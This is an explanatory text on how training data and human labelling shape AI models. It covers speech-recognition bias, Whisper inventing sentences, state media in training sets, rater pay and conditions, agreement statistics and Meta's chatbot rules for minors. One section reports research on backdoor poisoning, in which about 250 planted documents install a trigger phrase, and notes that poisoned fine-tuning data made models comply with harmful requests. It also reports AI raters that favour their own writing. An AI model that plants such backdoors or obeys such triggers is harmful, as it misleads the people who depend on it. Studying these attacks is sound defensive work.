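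Those systems are now out of date, but the gap remains. OpenAI reported an error rate of about 16% for its Whisper model on recordings from the same archive that had supplied the Black speakers' interviews, so accuracy has improved a good deal, although the clips were not identical. A lower error rate for one group also does not show how far it still trails another. *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper and two other models and found that all three still transcribed Standard American English more accurately than African American English, Chicano English or Spanglish.

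Koenecke and colleagues compared Black and white speakers saying identical short phrases, and the error rate was still about twice as high for the Black speakers. Unfamiliar vocabulary or grammar therefore can't fully explain the gap, which suggests a problem in how the systems had learned sounds. The researchers suspected that the training data included too few recordings of Black speakers, but the companies had not disclosed that data. Region may also account for some of the gap, because the white speakers were all Californians and the Black speakers lived in the eastern US.

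Better evidence comes from changing the data. In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at Amazon (2022) gave more weight to recordings from under-represented groups of a voice assistant's users. This narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups without reducing overall accuracy, so the data was at least part of the cause of the gap in that system.

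### Invented sentences

Whisper can also write down things that nobody said. OpenAI trained the first version on 680,000 hours of web audio with whatever transcripts came with it, because hiring people to transcribe that much speech would have cost too much. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the company removed many machine-made captions, trained a first model and inspected the sources on which that model made the most errors. It found many transcripts that were incomplete or out of step with the audio. Gopinath and colleagues heard of a similar check at an automotive company, and noted that a model trained on faulty labels may learn the same errors and so fail to flag them.

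*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper on about 13,000 short clips of speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were absent from the audio. The rate was somewhat higher for people with aphasia, whose speech tends to contain longer pauses. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. Some added violence. When one speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Other passages made up facts about people, such as their race, relationships or health, or imitated an authority, for example by thanking viewers or giving a web address.

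An error rate of 1% is more worrying in medical records than in holiday video captions, because a made-up drug can look as credible as a real one. Burke and Schellmann reported for the Associated Press in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had begun using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla, although OpenAI advised against using Whisper in high-risk settings. Nabla said it had adapted the model to medical language, and estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million visits. It also deleted the recordings for data safety, which protects patients' privacy but prevents doctors from checking a strange sentence against the audio. We cannot infer the error rate in those clinics from the study's 1%, because the recordings, and probably the software, were different.

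Some evidence suggests that bad transcripts cause the invented text. OpenAI links it to noisy training data, and a transcript that thanks viewers at the end of a silence looks very much like a leftover from video captions. Google's system did not invent text in the same way on the clips tested. But Whisper's design also contributes, because it predicts likely next words as well as transcribing sounds, and it may keep predicting them during silence. Retraining Whisper on only clean transcripts would separate the two causes, but outsiders can't do that without OpenAI's data.

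### Planted text

The problems described so far are unintentional, but someone could also damage a model deliberately, since anyone can publish a web page. One risk is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to attack a model barely depends on the model's size. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models,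 those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

Gibberish is annoying but not dangerous, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The team could also make models comply with harmful requests by poisoning the data used later for fine-tuning, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data, which is much harder to reach than the open web.

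The experiment also began with the planted documents already in the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated that 0.13% of attempts to plant text through public comments would get through crawling and filtering into a training set, so an attacker would need to try well over a hundred thousand pages to place 250 documents. That would be a lot of work by hand, but software could do it. Advertisements did not reach the text extracted from web pages.

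The same researchers trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over its rival, and the models did come to favour it. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations then removed much of the effect, and in the larger models less than 15% remained. A user who asks which car to buy would therefore get a weaker push than the raw training data suggests, although nobody would have told her about the push. (People can also try to skew a model through the ratings they give as its users.)

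### Propaganda

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes an open model for European languages, summarises later investigations that found the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood training data than to attract readers. The model's developers filtered Russian-language text especially heavily for this reason.

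The sites' vast output and few human readers suggest that they are meant for another audience, but the target could just as plausibly be search engines. Evidence about the effect on chatbots is mixed. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of answers, while 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly where there was little reliable coverage. NewsGuard had built its questions around claims the network was known to spread, and some of them invited a false answer, so its figure is a poor estimate of the rate in everyday use. Neither audit shows whether training is involved, because chatbots can also find the sites through live web search.

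The evidence is stronger that state media influence models even when nobody is targeting the models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached nearly 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, because other sites copy the text, so a developer who blocked only official sites would miss most of it.

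The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2, on additional scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on ordinary Chinese web text also made its answers more favourable, but by less. Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so the same articles would probably affect a commercial model less.

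Commercial chatbots show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report that human judges compared Chinese and English answers to the same political questions and found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Both results are correlations, and Chinese speakers may simply write more favourably about China. The researchers concede that no single study is decisive, but argue that state influence on training data best explains their six studies together. They believe this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million state media articles and identifies such media in training datasets across 114 languages.

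Intent makes little difference to the user. Someone who asks in her own language about a government may get its talking points in a neutral voice, with no newspaper's name to warn her. A developer can test for this by asking the same questions in several languages.

### What filters remove by mistake

Filtering more strictly to avoid these problems can create the gaps described above. C4, a widely used dataset that Google built from Common Crawl, excluded every page containing any word on a list of about 400 "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. The filter was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people. In the samples of removed pages that the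 researchers read, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

A word list can't distinguish pornography from health advice, or abuse from friends swearing at each other. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports that common methods of making language models less toxic, including further training on filtered text, left them worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. A gay teenager asking about safe sex might then get a vaguer answer than a straight classmate.

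Some harmful text is also useful. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) found that filtering out toxic pages made models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. Such filtering is a poor choice for a company that wants the same model to moderate a forum. Image filters have side effects too. When Creţu and colleagues removed pictures of children from the training data, their models had trouble drawing a playground and depicted a "woman" or a "mother" differently.

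Developers must remove illegal images whatever the drawbacks. They have more choice with offensive or one-sided text, and could score whole pages in context instead of rejecting them for one word. They should also have people read a sample of the rejected text, sorted by dialect and subject, before training begins.

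## Labelling: instructions, raters and checks

A model can learn to write a fluent letter to a landlord from web text, but people have to judge whether the letter is any good. To collect these judgements, a developer has to write instructions, find raters, decide how long they can spend on each item, and check the results. A poor decision at any of these steps can make a model more likely to give harmful answers, even if every rater follows the instructions.

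### Writing the guidelines

Labelling guidelines turn a vague aim, such as "helpful", into choices a rater can make. For the tenant's letter, they could require raters to mark down any draft that cites a law when she hasn't said where she lives. Raters given short guidelines fall back on their own tastes, while those given very long ones and little time will probably rely on the examples and skim the rest.

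Some developers now pay for a separate set of criteria for judging answers to each question. In *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) describes one such project at Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Software can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so the criteria take its place. They also make disputes easier to settle, because a reviewer can object to one criterion without rejecting the whole judgement. However, a chatbot trained to satisfy the criteria may miss something that nobody thought to include.

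Mistakes in the instructions affect every label made with them. Crowd workers for ImageNet, an influential image dataset, chose labels from an existing word database, and some of the available labels were offensive or pornographic. Rothschild (2025) argues in *Safe from the Start* that much of what developers call rater bias comes from the instructions and working conditions they impose. She wants developers to treat raters as auditors, since raters see individual items that model developers usually don't. ImageNet supports her argument about instructions, because the workers did not write the list of labels. It is weaker support for treating raters as auditors, since nobody knows whether the workers noticed the offensive terms or would have reported them.

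### Meta's rules for chats with children

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

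The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness. One approved sample answer praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, though the standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed the chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to write false stories about living people if it added a disclaimer.

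According to the document, acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Separating what a chatbot may say from what it should say is reasonable, because otherwise raters would have to reject every clumsy answer. But a rater who followed these standards would have had to rate a flirtatious reply to a child as acceptable. A supervisor checking that rating against the guidelines would have found no error, and two careful raters would have agreed on it. The public record does not show how many ratings relied on these passages, or whether the passages led to any particular conversation.

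Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He also admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. If the passages did contradict Meta's policies, several departments had approved the document without correcting them. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and declined to share the new version.

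In a letter urging Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, Senator Markey's office pointed out that the company officially bars children from its platforms but that its standards contained examples of chats with them. According to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*, Business Insider obtained new guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train the chatbots by late September 2025. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the guidelines prohibit romantic roleplay if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, as well as advice about intimacy for minors. These rules are clearer, but a rater who sees only the text of a chat may not know how old the user is.

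Documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general became public in January 2026. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that, according to the filing, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved minors' access to AI companions despite warnings from safety staff that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. The documents also indicate that he opposed explicit chats with minors but rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Meta called the state's account inaccurate and selective, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. Particle.news's *Meta Halts Teen Access to AI Characters* reported that, around the same time, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI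 characters worldwide while it built parental controls, but let them keep using its general assistant.

In March 2026 a jury in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $375 million. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered restrictions on AI chatbots for minors, among other measures. Huamani and Schuettler (2026) note in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the order protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta said it would appeal. The jury's findings concerned children's mental health and sexual exploitation on Meta's platforms in general, so they do not show whether the chatbot standards harmed any child.

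### Choosing and training raters

Most people can compare the tone of two letters to a landlord, but noticing that one cites a statute that does not exist takes some knowledge of tenancy law. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Because experts are expensive, developers have to decide which questions need one.

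In December 2024, Google changed how raters of its Gemini chatbot were to handle prompts outside their expertise. Many of these raters work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Under the earlier guidelines, they were to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidelines, Android Authority reported, they were not to skip such prompts but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the subject was outside their field.

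Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a niche cardiology question. A rater without medical training can judge whether the answer is clear and responds to the question, but probably not whether it gives the right drug dose. One contractor objected that the change could reduce accuracy by keeping prompts from reaching people who knew more about them. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, Google replied that contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

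This reply is only partly reassuring, because if Google uses the ratings to measure how well Gemini performs, uninformed ratings could still make a worse version look better. A developer can solve this problem by using the raters' notes to keep a non-expert's scores for style and discard those for accuracy.

Data workers may often be given work they are not prepared for. In *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers published by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. The true share could well be lower, because AWU-CWA is a union that organises these workers, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to respond.

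Good training usually includes practice items with feedback. Many developers also hide items with known answers among the real ones, to detect raters who are careless or have misunderstood the guidelines. These items measure whether a rater follows the guidelines, so under Meta's old standards, a rater who refused to approve a romantic reply to a child would have failed an item testing that rule.

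### Pay and time per item

The survey's respondents earned a median of $15 an hour. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. More than half of those with an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Raters at GlobalLogic described timers of about five minutes per task, according to Particle.news's summary of a Wired investigation. Raters with advanced degrees earned $28 to $32 an hour if GlobalLogic employed them directly, but $18 to $22 through outside agencies. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports that content moderators had to maintain 97% accuracy while the company forbade them from asking each other too many questions. This combination is bad for data quality because moderators can discover that a guideline is ambiguous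 by asking each other about it.

More than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in August 2025, according to HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025). Workers alleged that this was part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Google said that the raters are employees of Hitachi, which is responsible for their employment conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. Even if Hitachi is the employer, Google set the rule against skipping prompts, so it controls at least some of the conditions that affect its labels.

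Mercor's better-paid workers also have little security. 凤凰网 reports that Katya, an unemployed writer, joined a project there after an interview with an AI and agreed to install monitoring software on her computer. Her managers called the customer only "the client", so she did not know whose model she was training. Work stopped after two days, and Mercor cancelled the project a few days later. It then offered her another project, judging a chatbot's tone and how well it followed instructions. The induction was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she could no longer stay awake.

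### Do poor conditions make labels worse?

Neither the reports nor the union survey compared labels made under different conditions, so they can't confirm the common expectation that tired and hurried raters make more mistakes.

Experiments with crowd workers give mixed results on whether higher pay improves their work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people who were paid more per task completed more tasks but did them no better. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for accurate work did improve quality, but only on tasks where extra effort helped. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) studied speed instead. They rushed people through simple labelling tasks so fast that mistakes were inevitable, then corrected for them statistically.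 This was often about ten times as fast as majority voting.

These tasks were mostly quick and simple. Deciding whether a picture shows a dog takes a second, and more time hardly helps. Checking a legal citation takes several minutes, and a rater who runs out of time has to guess. Short time limits therefore probably reduce accuracy most on the difficult questions where users most need a correct answer. Higher pay alone may not fix this. A developer could measure the effect of time limits by giving the same items to two randomly chosen groups, one with five minutes per item and the other with fifteen, and comparing both sets of labels with an expert's.

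### Strain as a shared error

If one rater is careless and another too strict, their errors partly cancel out when a developer combines many ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe an error that would not cancel out. They suggest that raters under long strain, for example from reading about violence and self-harm, may come to prefer answers that comfort and validate a person without guiding them towards help. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift in the same way.

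Suppose raters who are not under strain would split evenly between a purely comforting answer and one that also suggests seeing a doctor. If strained raters make 20% of the judgements and choose the comforting answer 15 percentage points more often, the overall preference for it rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, from 50% to 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would not remove this shift.

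Shared conditions also make ratings from a large workforce less informative than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate the equivalent number of independent raters with a standard formula from survey statistics, which divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The size of each group working under shared conditions is n, and ρ measures how strongly the judgements within a group resemble one another. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the ratings are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people.

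RLHF can enlarge even a three-point shift. In the paper's model, the shift raises the comforting answer's score relative to the other answer's by about 0.12, and training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ). The number λ sets how strongly the developer penalises the chatbot for departing from its earlier behaviour. If λ is 1, the odds rise by about 13%, but if it is 0.1, they more than triple.

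All these figures are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk had no data from raters, and they acknowledge that most evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little from people who rank chatbot answers. They propose an audit that would put 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, with 50 prompts each on trauma, loneliness, neutral facts, and cases on the border between support and refusal. The audit could detect excessive comforting but could not show that strained raters caused it, because a company may have chosen a warm tone on purpose.

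Developers are better placed to test this hypothesis because they have the rating records. They could check whether a rater's preferences change during a long session or after a run of disturbing prompts. If preferences stay stable after the developer accounts for changes in the topics and guidelines, the hypothesis is probably wrong.

### Raters who use AI, and AI models that rate

Raters doing difficult tasks under time pressure may well ask a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the figure at around 30%. Asking workers not to use models and making it harder to copy and paste cut that by about half. The answers written with a model's help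 were good but resembled one another, so a developer paying for many human opinions may get fewer than it thinks. Both studies concerned writing tasks. When raters choose between two answers instead, there is less text to inspect, so it is harder to tell whether a model made the choice.

Many developers now use a model as the rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tülu 3, a family of open models, and some of the example answers used earlier in the models' training. Google may be moving in this direction too. Business Standard (2025) reported that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic's raters were helping to train a system that could replace them.

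AI raters are cheap and don't tire, and using them can spare people from reading descriptions of abuse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 also tended to favour longer answers, and its choice could depend on which answer came first. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models tend to score their own writing more highly than people do.

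Today's models are far more capable, but they may still have a shared preference. If one model makes a million ratings, its quirks affect all of them and can carry over to the next model without anyone seeing them. Developers can catch some of these problems by swapping the order of the answers and having people, including subject experts, independently rate a random sample.

### Measuring agreement

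Developers often check labels by giving some items to two raters and counting how often they agree. Suppose two raters each mark 10 of 100 messages as harmful, with five marked by both.

| | Second rater: harmful | Second rater: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First rater: fine | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 messages, so raw agreement is 90%. But because both call most messages fine, they would often agree even if each chose 10% of the messages at random to call harmful. The chance that both would call a message harmful is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and that both would call it fine is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 82%.

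Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance agreement the raters achieved. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk require a kappa above 0.6 for the categories in their proposed audit, so these two raters' agreement would be too low.

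When harm is rare, raters can have high raw agreement even if they disagree about which messages are harmful. Of the 15 messages that at least one of our two raters marked as harmful, both marked only five.

| Labels on 100 messages | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater marks 10 as harmful; they agree on 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| One marks 10; the other marks none | 90% | 90% | 0 |
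| Each marks one, but not the same one | 98% | 98.02% | −0.01 |
| Each marks 50; they agree on 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

In the second case, a rater who clicks "fine" on everything does as well on raw agreement as the attentive rater in the first case. An accuracy target has the same weakness. If GlobalLogic counted accuracy across all items and fewer than 3% were abusive, a moderator who approved everything would meet the 97% target.

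Kappa can also mislead. The raters disagree on ten messages in both the first and last cases, but kappa is much higher in the last because harmful messages are common there. A low kappa for a rare harm may therefore reflect the mix of messages as well as the raters' skill. It helps to report agreement on harmful messages separately, and to add suspected harmful messages to the test sample so that there are enough to measure agreement.

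### When raters agree and are wrong

No measure of agreement can detect a mistake that all the raters share. In the best-known example, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that tweets in African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive" in widely used collections of labelled tweets. A classifier trained on one collection flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. On other sets of tweets, classifiers trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English or by Black users.

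Differences in topic or swearing might explain part of the gap in the original labels, so the researchers ran an experiment. They told some raters a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race, and these raters were significantly less likely than the others to call the same tweets offensive. This is good evidence that the instructions contributed to the gap.

Labels also depend on who the raters are. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic. A company that recruits a narrow group of raters may get high agreement because the raters share the same blind spots.

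The problem persists in newer systems. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were, on average, about four percentage points less accurate at predicting human preferences when the text was in African American Language. The models also tended to score such text lower. The study does not show how much of this came from raters' labels and how much from the web text the models were first trained on. An assistant trained with such reward models is likely to answer speakers of African American Language in more formal English than their own, or to treat a friendly joke as abuse.

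### Settling disagreements

When two raters disagree, the cheapest solution is to ask a third and take the majority. A majority vote corrects slips, such as a misread message, but hides faults in the guidelines. If half the raters prefer the tenant's confident letter and half the cautious one, the guidelines probably don't specify how much legal caution matters.

A better procedure is to ask both raters for a short reason and send the dispute to someone who knows the subject. If the guidelines were unclear, the developer should correct them and have raters redo the affected items. If the raters understood the guidelines and still disagree, the disagreement shows that people's values differ, and whose view should count is a question for the next stage.

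Every label should also include the version number of the guidelines used to make it. When Meta deleted its passages about children, the ratings that contractors had already made did not change. Version numbers let a company find such ratings and remove them before the next round of training, when it might otherwise have to guess which ones followed the old guidelines.

### The people in the data

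Labelling often exposes people's private lives to the workers who do it. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that workers in Nairobi had been viewing intimate footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The workers were employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, to describe and categorise images and videos for training Meta's AI. They told the papers they had seen people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. One worker believed the wearers had not realised they were filming such moments, according to Business Standard (2026).

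Many outlets repeated the story, but the descriptions of the footage come from the same workers. Their account is credible because Sama did work for Meta, and Meta's terms say that it will in some cases review people's interactions with its AI. Reports differ on how much choice users had. Fortune (2026) attributes the footage to users who had opted into sharing data for AI training. The Decoder points out that the glasses' AI assistant has to process speech, images and sometimes video to work, that users can't turn this off, and that the terms allow Meta to share the data with third parties. Neither arrangement involves the consent of other people the camera records, such as someone who walks past it undressed.

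Less than two months after the reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which said 1,108 workers would lose their jobs. According to SigmaLive's *Meta layoffs after smart glasses explicit footage claims*, Meta said Sama did not meet its standards, which Sama disputes, and a Kenyan workers' organisation alleges that Meta was reacting to staff who had spoken out. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reported that the workers had six days' notice. A US class action and regulatory investigations in the UK and Kenya followed. The UK's data protection regulator called the allegations "concerning" and wrote to Meta for information, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

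Amazon, Google and Apple had faced a similar scandal over their voice assistants in 2019. Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people around the world to listen to and transcribe Alexa recordings. The Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor and found 153 in which nobody had clearly given the wake command. A contractor told the Guardian that Apple's reviewers regularly heard medical discussions, drug deals and couples having sex.

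Apple suspended the reviews and apologised. It then said it would keep recordings only from users who opted in, and that only its own employees would listen to them. These changes reduced how many users were exposed and how many people could listen, so Meta had a precedent when it decided how to handle footage from its glasses.

Reviewing text can also expose users' personal information. In 2025, four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they had seen users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They said such details were more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies (Smith, 2025).

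Some human review is hard to avoid, because a developer can't correct a system's errors on speech or images that nobody checks. But a rater labelling a sofa doesn't need to see the person on it. Software can discard accidental recordings, blur faces and bodies, and mask phone numbers before a rater opens the file. Sama banned personal devices in its office, which makes leaks less likely but doesn't limit what the workers see.

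### The people who label

Raters who make chatbots safer may have to read or watch the content that the chatbot should refuse. Fraizer describes Rachael Sawyer, a GlobalLogic subcontractor who helps train Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. She received a waiver acknowledging that the work could be dangerous for her mental health, but she did not sign it, and her conditions stayed the same. Only 23% of the workers in the union survey had health insurance through their employer.

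A waiver does not reduce a rater's exposure to harmful content, though it may protect the company from a lawsuit. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) tested a tool that shows moderators a blurred image and lets them reveal parts as needed. The tool reduced their exposure to harmful content without making them slower or less accurate. Developers can also use hash lists and classifiers to remove known material first, limit the hours each person spends on the rest, and pay for counselling.

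Raters also need a safe way to report problems. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic fired Ricardo Levario, one of the union's organisers, within hours of its human resources chief responding to a complaint Levario had made to Hitachi. Whatever the company's reasons, colleagues who see this may hesitate to report that a guideline approves something harmful. A named contact at the developer would let them report problems without going through the contractor's management.

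## Combining judgements and training on them

When raters understand the guidelines and still disagree, the developer has to decide how much each judgement counts. Suppose five raters score a joke about wheelchair users from 0 (harmless) to 10 (very harmful). Four give it 1, and the fifth, who uses a wheelchair, gives it 9. The developer could combine these scores in several ways.

| Rule | Result for the joke | Case for the rule | Drawback |
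|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless, by four to one | Cheap, and corrects slips | Discards the fifth judgement |
| Averaging | 2.6 out of 10 | Reflects how strongly people feel | Five mildly uneasy raters could produce the same 2.6 |
| Keeping the full spread | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | Preserves the disagreement | Someone must still decide what the chatbot does |
| Weighting the affected group | 5 out of 10, if wheelchair users' scores count for half | Gives more say to the people the joke could hurt | The developer picks the group and the weight |

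Majority voting works better for questions with a right answer, such as whether a statute exists, than for questions of judgement. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 online posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

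Most of these splits probably reflect differences in judgement rather than carelessness. The raters also highlighted the words behind their choices, and those who chose different labels often highlighted much the same words, sometimes exactly the same ones. They seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for the labels. With only three raters per post, though, any single two-to-one split could still be a mistake.

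The researchers trained one classifier on majority labels and another on the share of raters who chose each label, such as two-thirds hate speech and one-third offensive. A third learned to predict 106 raters individually and averaged the predictions. All three were right on at least 80% of the posts that raters had agreed on, but on only 55% to 58% of those they had disagreed on. These figures are hard to interpret because a prediction apparently counted as correct if it matched the majority label, which penalises a classifier for learning the minority's view. The classifiers differed more in confidence. When the majority-trained classifier wrongly labelled a post on the border between hate speech and offensive, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the classifier that modelled individual raters. A moderation tool could use that lower confidence to send doubtful posts to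 a person.

Giving more weight to the affected group's ratings can recover some of what a majority vote loses. Muhumuza and colleagues cite Fleisig and colleagues (2023), who predicted how members of the group targeted by a statement would rate it. In another method, jury learning, the developer chooses which kinds of raters make up the "jury" each time the model makes a decision. Both methods require records of raters' backgrounds, which HateXplain lacks. They also require people to read abuse aimed at their own community, so Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that such work be voluntary and properly paid, with mental health support.

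Picking one winner can also discard answers that most raters would accept. If someone asks when Malaysia became independent, a chatbot could reasonably say 1957, when Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts, with three people judging three answers to each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, two or more answers each won approval from at least two of the three people.

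The researchers attribute this to Malaysia's cultural plurality, but their figure is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer. The figure mainly reflects how many answers were acceptable, which is still a reason not to treat the runners-up as mistakes.

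### The Bradley-Terry model

Raters who rank chatbot answers usually say which of two they prefer, without giving scores. The standard way to turn such choices into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

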